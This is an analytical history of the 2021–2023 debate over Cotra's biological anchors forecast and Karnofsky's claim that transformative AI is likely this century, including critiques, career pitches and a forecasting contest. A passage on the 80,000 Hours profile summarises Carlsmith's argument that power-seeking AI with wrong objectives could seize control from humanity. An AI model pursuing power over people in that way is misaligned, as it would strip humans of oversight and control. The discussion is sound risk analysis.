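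Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the people discussing these ideas were few and much alike, and that a claim to live in the most important century resembles self-delusion. He disagreed that everyone should therefore wait for a mature field of experts. If the claim was true, waiting could waste decades, as it would have if greenhouse emissions had only recently begun to rise and nobody had yet founded climate science. He also thought that a person who always demands consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem, so he accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity".

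His remaining reason was about publicity. He cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get the right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had spent years looking for a fatal flaw in the idea without finding one. He thought any better critics would respond only once the idea was well known, so he presented the series as an attempt both to win it broader credibility and to expose it to criticism.

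These are good reasons to investigate and prepare, even at a probability of 10%, but they don't raise the probability. The hypothesis's survival is also weak evidence for it if, as Karnofsky suspected, the people best able to refute it might not have bothered to engage.

### Where people could find it

Karnofsky released each post as audio on the main podcast services and the whole series as a PDF of more than 200 pages. Copies of the posts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where readers argued with him in the comments. He also made his case to journalists.

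With so many copies, corrections did not reach everyone. One forum reader objected to a sentence in the summary of Cotra's report that said being able to pay for all the computing power would be enough to develop transformative AI. The reader thought this misdescribed the assumption, which is that computing power is the main bottleneck and that the rest would be affordable by then. Karnofsky changed the sentence to say that transformative AI "would (likely) follow". He made the change only on Cold Takes because editing the forum version could cause bugs, and he said elsewhere in the comments that he was limiting corrections to the blog. Forum readers continued to see the stronger wording.

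## The dispute over what the estimate could show, 2021–2022

Karnofsky wrote a follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, in which he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report. Some came from people who could not see why he gave the report any weight. He accepted that it does not identify the most likely year for transformative AI. A climate model is meant to account for every major influence on temperature, so it produces a particular figure, however uncertain. Cotra's report, by contrast, left out influences on AI timelines that anyone could already name and that would almost certainly matter.

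Her calculation also estimates the cost of a single enormous training run, while Karnofsky expected many systems to bring about transformative AI together, as he had written of PASTA. He expected early commercial uses to bring in funding and produce data on how people work with AI, and the systems to gradually become less narrow.

He still thought the report could show which dates would be surprising. He called this "bounding" the timeline, and said it was enough for his purpose of deciding how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century.

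### The bounding argument

Karnofsky did not lay out the argument formally, but for the claim about this century it comes to three premises:

1. As much computation as evolution used would be enough to find transformative AI by trial and error.
2. That much computation, or some cheaper way to the same result, becomes affordable this century.
3. Other obstacles, such as missing data or ideas, give way over several decades because people have strong incentives to remove them.

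If all three hold, it would be surprising to reach 2100 without transformative AI. Karnofsky expressed this surprise as probabilities, and said how far someone's estimates could differ from his before he would have trouble understanding their view.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% | 40–50% |
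| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third | 80–90% |

On most subjects he would have expressed "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" as a probability of 60–65%. For 2060 he lowered the figure to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof.

The bottom row matters most for the public argument. Its bounds include "likely this century" but also a probability of one-third, so by Karnofsky's standard, someone who thinks transformative AI will probably not arrive by 2100 holds a defensible view. Cotra's range for reasonable people started at about 60% for the same year, so Karnofsky allowed considerably more doubt than she did.

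### Whether evolution's computation would be enough

The main reason to believe the premise about evolution is that natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how to do it. Karnofsky argued that even if human brains reason in some unique way, rerunning the whole history of natural selection should produce it again. He called the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning can make progress much faster than natural selection.

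However, Cotra counted only the computation that nervous systems did. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that animals also needed a world to evolve in. For most of her anchors, she could reasonably ignore the training environment, because storing text or running an Atari game takes little computation. Simulating a world rich enough for intelligence to evolve in would take far more, and her total of 1e41 FLOP does not include it.

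Errors in the count of animals and neurons look less serious than leaving out the environment, which could matter a great deal. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a later draft review of the criticisms, includes a separate estimate based on thermodynamics, with an upper bound of about 2e40 FLOP. That is a fifth of Cotra's figure, and a factor of five hardly matters in a calculation like this one.

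### Whether anyone could afford it

Karnofsky wrote that by 2100, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford to do as many computations as all animals in history. This is true only if better algorithms count as extra computation. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the evolution anchor's requirement every two years, up to a 100,000-fold reduction. The median requirement therefore falls from 1e41 FLOP with 2020 methods to 1e36 FLOP by 2100.

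Her other assumptions give a rough idea of what a developer could buy by then. A budget of 1% of the largest economy's output, growing at 3% a year, reaches about $2.4 trillion in 2100. If a dollar buys a million times as much computation as in 2025, it buys 4e23 FLOP, and the whole budget buys

$2.4 trillion × 4e23 FLOP per dollar ≈ 1e36 FLOP

The budget and the median requirement meet almost exactly at the end of the century, which is consistent with the roughly 50% probability by 2100 that Karnofsky reported for this anchor. If the millionfold improvement is counted from 2020 instead, the budget buys only about a quarter as much compute.

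At the same price, 1e41 FLOP would cost about $250 quadrillion, or 100,000 times the budget. This leaves a gap between the first two premises. Blind search is most likely to succeed with the full 1e41 FLOP, since that is Cotra's estimate of how much computation evolution used, but on her projections nobody can afford that much this century. Developers might afford 1e36 FLOP, which is enough only if somebody learns to match evolution's results with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Over 80 years this seems quite plausible, because natural selection is an inefficient way to search. But the argument then depends on researchers finding new ideas, even before considering data and other obstacles.

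The 50% also depends on how much people will spend. In Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Scott Alexander tried different but reasonable inputs. He lowered the spending ceiling from 1% of national output to 0.1%, cut economic growth to 2% a year, and assumed slower hardware progress but faster algorithmic progress. Transformative AI would then probably not arrive this century under the two most conservative anchors, evolution and long-horizon, with about a 40% chance by 2100 under the long-horizon anchor. The other four anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070.

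Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. If that anchor implies even odds of transformative AI by 2100, it contributes only about 5 of the 78 percentage points for that year, and nearly all the rest comes from anchors that require less computation. Someone who accepts evolution as a ceiling but has no view on those other anchors can justify even odds at best. To call transformative AI "likely", that person must also think there is a fair chance that much less computation will be enough.

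One commenter on LessWrong proposed a simple way to estimate that chance. If we know only that a quantity lies between two limits many orders of magnitude apart, a sensible first guess is to give each order of magnitude the same probability. There are 18 orders of magnitude between 1e23 FLOP, which had proved insufficient by 2020, and 1e41 FLOP. The budget for 2100 covers 13 of them even with no improvement in algorithms, which gives a 72% chance. Allowing for Cotra's 10% chance that evolution's computation would fall short reduces this to about 65%.

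Another commenter doubted that a ceiling for one method is much evidence about others. Neural networks might stop improving at some size, however much computation evolution used. That is a good reason not to rely on the 65%, but the exercise shows that "likely" doesn't depend on Cotra's particular weights, provided that methods that need less computation than evolution used exist somewhere in the range.

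### Data, training environments and missing ideas

Many sceptics thought Cotra's dates were too early because they believed computation was not the real limit. Karnofsky had already taken seriously the problem of giving a system enough tries at a task such as research. Sceptics added that some tasks might be impossible to learn by trial and error at any scale, or that the field might need an idea nobody had thought of yet.

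A LessWrong commenter who worked on tests for language models argued that a lack of suitable data could limit the gains from additional computation. GPT-3 could learn from text that people had already written, because predicting the next word needs no specially prepared data. If that approach stopped yielding improvements, the commenter saw no obvious way to use more computation. The commenter also saw very little progress over the previous ten years in building language datasets, and thought researchers could not even measure how close a model was to general understanding.

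Another commenter replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments and collect examples. The first commenter answered that buying data works for translation or labelled video, which people have already tackled because they are easy. But nobody knew what a dataset for transformative AI would contain, the commenter argued, so it was unclear what the 2,000 people should make.

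Karnofsky answered all these objections as he had answered the one about missing breakthroughs, by saying that researchers would have decades to work on the problems. In the follow-up, he noted that the 40 years to 2060 are about as long as the time since the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, and that the 80 years to 2100 are longer than the whole history of programmable digital computers. He argued that as AI spread through the economy, companies would collect more data and put more effort into whatever was holding it back. He also thought that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute", so they could use wasteful methods.

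AI researchers had already worked for decades without building transformative AI. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader defended earlier dates by listing several separate ways AI could reach a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky replied that there had been many possible ways forward in 1970 and 1990 too, and asked what had changed. The same question applies to his own argument about 2100. He suggested that the relevant change was the prospect of training models as large as a human brain, and his argument about this century also allows much more time. But neither the prospect of such models nor the longer period shows that money and time can remove the remaining obstacles.

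If there is an 80% chance that enough computation becomes affordable, and other routes to transformative AI are set aside, the chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles has to be at least 63% for the total probability to stay above one-half. It has to be about 83% to reach Karnofsky's two-thirds. Karnofsky didn't derive his figure this way, and including breakthroughs that bypass the big training run would raise the total. Still, the total depends heavily on a judgement about incentives and time, for which Cotra's calculation gives no number.

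### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong and had been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s. The piece is a long imaginary dialogue in which he argues with past forecasters and then with a character called OpenPhil.

The dialogue starts with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec estimated that a brain does 1e13 operations per second and projected when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his projection, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky then turns to Kurzweil's similar forecast and to an unnamed person who around 2006 estimated that evolution had needed about 1e43 operations. This person thought Moravec's only mistake was to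 count the operations needed to run a brain instead of those needed to design one. Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had made the same kind of repair, with network parameters and training runs in place of evolution, and that it could not fix the method.

Yudkowsky explained his reason with an analogy to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts of computation seems sensible only because nobody knows the details of how either one uses it.

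On his account, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they cannot measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third. Biology supplies one data point, the amount of computing power evolution needed with its very alien methods.

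Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought this rate implied that someone with the techniques of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. He thought this was plainly false, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. New methods do more than reduce the computation that old ones need, and he expected the people who eventually build AGI to use an approach whose computation Cotra had not estimated at all.

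Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a generalisation credited to Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. He suspected that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had let the model produce the date that sounds reasonable.

### Why this threatens the median more than the century

Platt's law concerns where forecasters put their central date, not whether transformative AI will arrive within 80 years. A forecaster who unconsciously favoured a date near 2050 could still be right that it will arrive by 2100. The argument about new methods also casts doubt on any particular year, but over a long period it gives more reason to expect that researchers will find less compute-intensive methods than that they won't.

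Early in the dialogue, Yudkowsky called "AGI eventually" one of the rare predictable facts about the future, because brains prove that the problem can be solved and people keep making progress on it. He declined to name a year but admitted that he behaved like someone whose median estimate was well before 2050.

However, Yudkowsky's agreement with the conclusion does not support Cotra's evidence for it. The OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation at least sets a soft upper limit on the computation required. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the imagined system would work. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's architecture would stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. If he was right, even a budget large enough for the whole training run would not produce transformative AI, and the anchors that require less computation, which supply most of the 80%, would no longer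 be good evidence. This was among the most testable claims in the dialogue, and Astral Codex Ten later credited Cotra with being right about scaling.

The character then asks how Yudkowsky can know that the estimate is too late if it is uninformative. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair and separates two claims: the biological estimate is very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, and his own view of the field, which doesn't depend on biology, suggests that Cotra's dates are too late. A reader who accepted only the first claim would lose Cotra's reason for expecting transformative AI this century and would have only Yudkowsky's judgement to consider in its place.

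Moravec's forecast, which Yudkowsky recounts, gave a date that was too early. A sceptic could cite the same failure as a reason to expect AI much later than 2050, which would weaken the claim about this century more than anything Yudkowsky argued.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied on LessWrong later that month. He thought most of the critique targeted assumptions the report does not make. Cotra had written that by the time developers could afford to build transformative AI by scaling up the deep learning of 2020, someone may well have built it that way or by a cheaper method. She had not claimed that they would build it by scaling. In principle, the possibility of cheaper methods makes her probabilities too low. She had treated them as central estimates anyway because other considerations, including a general burden of proof, favored lower ones.

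Karnofsky found only one passage in the dialogue that addressed the bounding argument, the exchange about a soft upper limit, and he and Yudkowsky did disagree there. Karnofsky didn't think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it probably would be, given huge amounts of computation and decades of further work on methods and training environments. He also wouldn't have bet on a new approach replacing deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

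Karnofsky replied to the analogy with electricity by listing what would make power use a worthwhile basis for a forecast, in a passage that Alexander later quoted at length. He would take power use seriously if AI systems reliably got better as they used more power, if they were just approaching the brain's consumption, and if they had begun to see and recognise speech at around that point. Unlike power use, computation met these conditions. This is the better answer to the analogy because it gives an observed relationship between computation and performance, whereas Yudkowsky had pointed only to ignorance.

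Karnofsky responded to Platt's law by pointing out that his own median was 40 years away and that some people who used the report had medians of 15 years or less, so the framework did not force anyone to forecast 30 years. Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong commenter, checked the law against a collection of past forecasts. According to Alexander, the trend line did not fit them well, but it fit better when Barnett excluded forecasts later than 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary. The median forecast in the reduced set was 25 years away.

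Karnofsky then defended Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020. He argued that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, the prediction looks good compared with the common view that the subject could be ignored. But 2060 was Karnofsky's own median, so this defence persuades only people who already roughly share his dates.

His main reply accurately describes what Cotra wrote, but it weakens the public argument. If the calculation gives a loose limit, which Cotra then adjusted by judgement, the 80% comes partly from the calculation and partly from her sense of how far to trust it, and readers cannot tell how much comes from each.

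### Alexander's essay

In February 2022 Alexander explained the dispute to the large readership of Astral Codex Ten in an essay subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". He went through Cotra's method step by step, then asked whether the whole approach might be worthless.

Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, takes its size as the anchor, and extends the trend in the length of ocean liners until ships are as big as the moon. After a little adjustment, the scientist gets 2052. The mistake is to track a quantity that is easy to measure when the obstacle is learning how rockets work. Alexander then gave Cotra's likely answer, that computation and understanding can partly replace each other. Someone with no understanding could in principle rerun evolution, and better understanding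 reduces the computation needed. Her term for algorithmic progress represents this reduction.

The most useful material he passed on came from the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, and that hardware explained more of the progress. More computation also lets researchers run more experiments and so find better methods. If Shulman was right, cheap computation would help remove the shortage of ideas, and the second premise of the bounding argument would support the third.

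Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that no amount of computation would make an old-fashioned chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each method improves with computation only up to a limit, which new methods mostly raise. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, offered evidence from chess. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But 1995 software could not match the 2015 standard of play on any realistic amount of hardware. The chess record therefore supports Shulman on progress over a short range and Yudkowsky on the limits of old methods.

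Alexander mildly favoured Cotra's side. He was impressed by Shulman's model and by a table from Christiano in which natural designs usually outperformed human ones by only a few orders of magnitude. The report barely changed his beliefs, because its median lay between those of a forecasting site and the 2017 survey of researchers, which he had already roughly averaged. He recognised that this agreement might mean only that everyone was drawn to the same comfortable date, and that the site's forecasters could have read Cotra.

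He saw little practical difference between Cotra's dates and Yudkowsky's. He compared Cotra to a professor who announces that the sun will explode in five minutes rather than five seconds. That conclusion was sensible for readers who already took AI risk seriously, but less useful to those who doubted that AI would transform anything this century, because the essay compares two people who expect it to and gives far less space to the case for much later dates.

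### What "80% by 2100" leaves out

Someone who sees the 80% figure alone will probably take it as a measured probability that AI transforms the world by 2100. On Karnofsky's account, they should read it more loosely, to mean that transformative AI this century is a serious possibility and that 80% is close to the highest probability a careful person could give.

The 80% comes mainly from a forecast of when computation becomes affordable. Sceptics who think a lack of data or ideas could hold AI back would therefore say that anyone who sees something other than computation as the main obstacle should lower it, perhaps to below one-half.

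Yudkowsky argued for discarding the number, but not for worrying less. He objected to false precision about timing and thought the date was probably too late. In his view, the figure carried almost no information, and the most dangerous conclusion a reader could draw from "by 2100" was that the matter could wait a few decades.

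## Career advice, courses and pitches, 2021–2023

While forecasters argued over what the biological anchors could show, organisations that recruit people to AI safety were writing for readers, most of whom would never open Cotra's report. The report addresses only how soon the danger might come, but someone choosing a degree or a first job also wants to know whether the danger is real and whether one more person could do anything about it.

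80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, released a podcast interview with Cotra in January 2021. She told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum soon afterwards that the draft report was one of the subjects discussed.

### The 80,000 Hours profile of 2022

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), its longest and most detailed problem profile. Hilton wrote it for people who had spent some time on the organisation's website but otherwise knew little about effective altruism. The views were mainly his own, though the website director and chief executive broadly agreed with them.

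Hilton began by saying that many AI experts see a non-negligible chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median researcher in several surveys had put that chance between 2% and 5%, although in a 2022 survey a quarter of respondents put it at zero and almost half put it at 10% or more. He then argued that AI is advancing extremely quickly and that power-seeking systems could threaten humanity's survival. He thought that even without power-seeking, AI could worsen wars or strengthen totalitarian governments. He concluded that people can reduce these risks and that hardly anyone is trying to.

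Most of the profile concerns power-seeking. Hilton followed Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra had used. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that agents much more intelligent than people would be dangerous if they had the wrong objectives, because gaining power over people would help them achieve those objectives. The first of his six premises is that building such agents will be possible and affordable by 2070. The others concern whether developers would want to build them, how hard it would be to give them safe objectives, and whether failures could make humanity permanently lose control of its future. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to over 10%. Cotra's work bears directly only on the first premise.

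The recorded version of the profile lasts two hours and 40 minutes. Less than five minutes of it cover when to expect transformative AI, and nearly an hour covers power-seeking. Cotra's estimate appears in those five minutes, alongside surveys and other forecasts, but she had already revised it by then. Stein-Perlman (2022) told forum readers about the change on 3 August, less than four weeks before the profile came out, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. One commenter wanted the title to mention the 15% chance by 2030 as well, so that readers would not think they were safe until 2040.

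Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a later survey of forecasts, lists her new probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The figure for 2036 had roughly doubled in two years. The probability by 2036 matters to someone planning the first half of a career, so a newcomer would have drawn quite different advice from the two versions of her estimate.

### How much of the case depends on the dates

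Hilton's overall guess was a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. He based it on other people's estimates of the risk, so Cotra's forecast was not a term in any calculation. A rough way to see what her dates contribute is to split the risk into two factors:

chance of catastrophe = chance that transformative AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

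If transformative AI has Cotra's 80% chance of arriving, Hilton's 10% total chance of catastrophe implies a 12.5% chance given arrival. Cotra's figure runs only to 2100, about 20 years short of Hilton's period. If the 12.5% stays fixed, the total falls to 7.5% with the 60% from Cotra's conservative version and to 2.5% with Davidson's 20%. If transformative AI were certain to arrive, the total would rise only to 12.5%.

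Disagreement about the danger itself changes the total far more. Hilton reported that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, a range of at least a hundredfold. In a later version of the profile, he guessed about 1% and called himself one of the less worried people at 80,000 Hours, where staff estimates ranged from 1% to 55%, with a median of 15%. These colleagues presumably knew the same forecasts of when AI would arrive. A reader who rejected Cotra's report altogether would therefore lose only a modest part of the case for taking the risk seriously.

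The reader would lose more of the case for acting now. Hilton listed the best arguments that he might be wrong, and the first was that people might have a lot of time to work on the problem. If transformative AI is 70 years away, a young person could reasonably work on something more pressing and leave AI to people who will know what the systems look like. Later dates make this argument stronger even if the eventual danger stays the same.

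The last part of the case, that few people work on the problem, doesn't depend on a forecast. Hilton estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500, and that spending to reduce the worst risks was around $50 million in 2020. He put annual spending on making AI more capable at $1 billion to $340 billion. Even the lower figure is 20 times the safety spending. He gives the ratio as around 100 in a footnote, which looks like a mistake.

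Hilton thanked nearly 50 people for reviewing the profile or commenting on it, including Cotra, Carlsmith and Katja Grace. Their help made it less likely that he had misreported their work. But the profile was an introduction for newcomers, and several of the people who checked it had also supplied its evidence.

One reader of the announcement worried that some safety work could backfire, and gave AI forecasting as a possible example because it creates excitement about AI and so attracts investment. Hilton replied that when he tried to imagine a world without any such forecasting, it did not seem safer. Neither had measurements, but the worry applies in particular to public use of Cotra's estimate, because predicting when world-changing AI will arrive also gives people a reason to invest in it.

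In February 2023, the podcast Hear This Idea rebroadcast the recording of Hilton's profile as an introduction to a series of episodes on AI. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, announced the article that eventually replaced the profile.

### "A real chance in your lifetime"

Few people will listen to an argument for nearly three hours before deciding whether they are interested. One short pitch is that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving in your lifetime, that it could go catastrophically wrong, and that few people are working on the problem.

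A reader who was 25 in 2022 turns 39 in 2036, 65 in 2062 and 85 in 2082. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the critique from Training for Good's exercise, lists Cotra's conservative, best-guess and aggressive figures. The conservative median is 2090 and the aggressive one 2040. Linear interpolation between the published figures gives approximate probabilities for the years in between. The table also includes Davidson's central estimate and the median answer of 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) in a forecasting tournament.

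| Forecast | By age 39 | By age 65 | By age 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, conservative | 2% | about 25% | about 43% |
| Cotra, best guess | 18% | about 57% | about 69% |
| Cotra, aggressive | 45% | about 65% | about 78% |
| Davidson | 8% | about 13% | about 17% |
| Superforecasters | about 7% | about 34% | about 56% |

The milestones differ, since Davidson forecast AGI and the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI existed. Still, every row gives this reader a non-negligible chance of living to see something like transformative AI. Convergence Analysis made the same point about the superforecasters. They were among the most sceptical groups in its survey, but their answers still put such AI within this century and within the lifetimes of many people now alive. The pitch therefore doesn't need Cotra's median, or her report at all, if the speaker claims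 only "a real chance".

Saying "probably in your lifetime" requires a much higher probability, and Davidson's figure and Cotra's conservative one are both too low. Epoch AI compared five quantitative models and gave half of the total weight to Cotra's, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 78%. At the same relative weights, the other four average only about 24%, so among the models, support for "probably" comes almost entirely from hers. Surveys and forecasting communities also put the chance by 2100 well above one-half. Convergence Analysis advised some caution about such agreement, because forecasters may be copying one another.

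Forecasts from surveys of researchers also changed considerably. The research group AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, and the date for even odds of human-level AI went from 2061 to 2060 in the 2022 round. A year later it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, so a recruiter who relied on the survey had to change the date they gave.

Even the modest version of the pitch depends on how dangerous transformative AI would be, as well as when it arrives. Using the earlier 12.5% chance of catastrophe, the reader's chance of seeing a catastrophe by age 85 is about 9% on Cotra's best guess and about 2% on Davidson's estimate. Someone who accepts Cotra's dates but thinks transformative AI would be ten times less dangerous gets a figure below 1%, which is lower than the 2% from Davidson's much later dates and the original risk. For most listeners, then, the argument about power-seeking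 should matter more than the timeline.

Jamie Harris, commenting on the profile, described how applicants aged 16 to 18 in the United Kingdom reacted to a talk by the philosopher William MacAskill. They very often doubted that the future was on course to be good, and so worth saving. Harris had also met people who didn't expect to feel motivated by such an abstract problem. These are one person's impressions, but a better forecast would not answer either objection.

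Planning a career requires more precise dates than the pitch provides. On the aggressive version of Cotra's forecast, our reader would be 43 when the chance of transformative AI reaches 50%, and six more years of study would use up a third of the time until then. On the conservative version, our reader would be 93, and slow work such as training other people looks much better. "A real chance in your lifetime" is true on both versions, so it doesn't help the listener choose between them.

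Recruiters also sometimes got the numbers wrong. In 80,000 Hours' transcript of a later interview with Cotra, the host recalls that she once gave a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2036, when our reader would be 39. Her figure was about 15%, and the transcriber may have misheard "fifteen" as "fifty". The host also used Karnofsky's looser definition of transformative AI.

### A contest to change the funder's mind

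Open Philanthropy, whose work was the source of many of these dates, offered prizes in 2023 for essays that challenged its views on AI. One question was how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to about 45%. For the contest, AGI meant roughly AI that developers could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The organisers also welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA, because they were interested in the potential threat to humanity's existence.

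Linear interpolation between Cotra's original figures for 2036 and 2050 gives about 34% for 2043, which is within the judges' range. Her revised figures give about 53%, which is above it. The definitions differ, but the judges do not seem to have simply adopted her latest dates.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued that even the most sceptical judge was far too confident. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They read the contest's definition strictly, as requiring that AI do most human work for less than $25 an hour and that companies have deployed it at scale by 2043. They listed the events that would have to happen first and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had occurred.

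| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
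| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even 3% was unlikely, and that getting more than 10% would require unreasonably high inputs.

The lowest probability in the list, for running costs, comes from a biological anchor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. At Cotra's price for 2025, a model that needs 1e16 FLOP per second costs about $90 an hour, and on her hardware trend the cost falls below $25 around 2030. A model that needs as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate would still cost roughly $6,000 to $60,000 an hour in 2043. Their forecast gives this step more than a negligible chance only because they were very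 uncertain how closely AGI would match the brain and allowed for a requirement thousands of times smaller.

This disagreement also affects the claim about the century. Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays Cotra's middle case by about seven years, so five or six such increases would move it from the mid-2040s into the 2080s, even before allowing for the caps on progress in hardware and algorithms.

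The obvious objection to the essay is that multiplying enough steps makes anything look improbable. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. The essay's steps average 58%, but they would have to average about 79% to reach the judges' lowest answer and about 92% to reach their highest. Someone who splits one uncertain event into several and is slightly too pessimistic about each will be far too pessimistic overall.

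Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that their method would be unfair if they had ignored alternative routes to AGI or estimated each step as though the earlier ones hadn't happened, but they denied doing either. They left open which algorithms would work. They also assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, and that it would face a higher risk of war and regulation because AGI would frighten governments and rival states.

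This is a fair answer to the charge of simple double counting, but the steps could still be more closely linked than they are in the essay's estimate. Karnofsky argued that AI that can do research would help design better robots and chips, so success with the algorithms would make the hardware steps much easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware quickly, because semiconductor physics was already limiting energy efficiency. Their low total depends partly on rejecting Karnofsky's feedback loop for the years before 2043. The estimate of the brain has a smaller effect, since raising the probability of the running-cost step from 16% to 95% brings the total only to about 2.4%.

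The choice of milestone matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised that a superintelligent system able to attack humanity once, for example with an engineered virus, would be dangerous at any running cost. They set such cases aside because the contest's definition concerns cheap, general labour. Without the steps on running costs, robots and mass production, the remaining seven give a probability of about 9% by 2043. This figure is rough, because they estimated the later probabilities assuming the omitted steps had succeeded. Even so, it is close to the most sceptical judge's answer and more than 20 times the essay's headline estimate.

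Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AGI was likely eventually and could threaten humanity's existence, and they expected its probability to be much higher after 2043. The reader who was 25 in 2022 will be 46 that year, and could have another 40 years to see transformative AI even if the essay is right about 2043.

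## Newspapers, podcasts, books and explainers, 2021–2023

Karnofsky's argument reached a general news audience in October 2021, when he spent an hour and a half on the columnist Ezra Klein's podcast. The New York Times published the transcript as *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021). Klein was a friendly host who had been influenced by effective altruism for five or six years and gave much of his money through GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded. He still warned listeners that the episode would go to some very strange places, and admitted that he had a lot of trouble believing the wilder predictions.

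### What Klein's listeners heard

The conversation began with malaria and GiveWell, which Karnofsky said looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as randomised trials of bed nets. Klein quoted GiveWell's estimate that $3,000 to $5,000 can save a life. Karnofsky then described how he came to run Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and does not require such strong evidence. Klein called it the more speculative side of effective altruism, but he thought its spending was a reason to listen, because someone who makes grants and commissions research has to be serious about questions that don't always sound serious.

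Karnofsky did have a motive to get the answer right, but the grants also gave him a position to defend. When Klein asked what an ordinary person could do, Karnofsky said research on keeping advanced AI under control was one of the few things he felt sure would help, and he mentioned that his foundation paid for such work. The New York Times left its audience to weigh these two facts.

Karnofsky's argument about AI rested on the feedback loop from his blog series. He told Klein that people had once driven such a loop, until families stopped having more children as they grew richer, and that AI that could do research would restore it. He based this on the economics of growth, including Open Philanthropy's own report on explosive growth.

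Klein questioned Karnofsky about the loop, saying that growth often uses up resources and that many good ideas have to wait for something physical, such as human trials for new drugs or wood for houses. Karnofsky answered that AI systems need little besides metal, electricity and cooling, all of which are plentiful in space. He thought that with enough researchers, many candidate drugs could go into trials at once, even if each trial still took years. He added that if nobody could turn the new wealth into better human lives, that would be very bad news, but not a reason to ignore the prospect. Cotra's calculation doesn't address these objections, because Klein was asking what would happen after somebody had trained the system.

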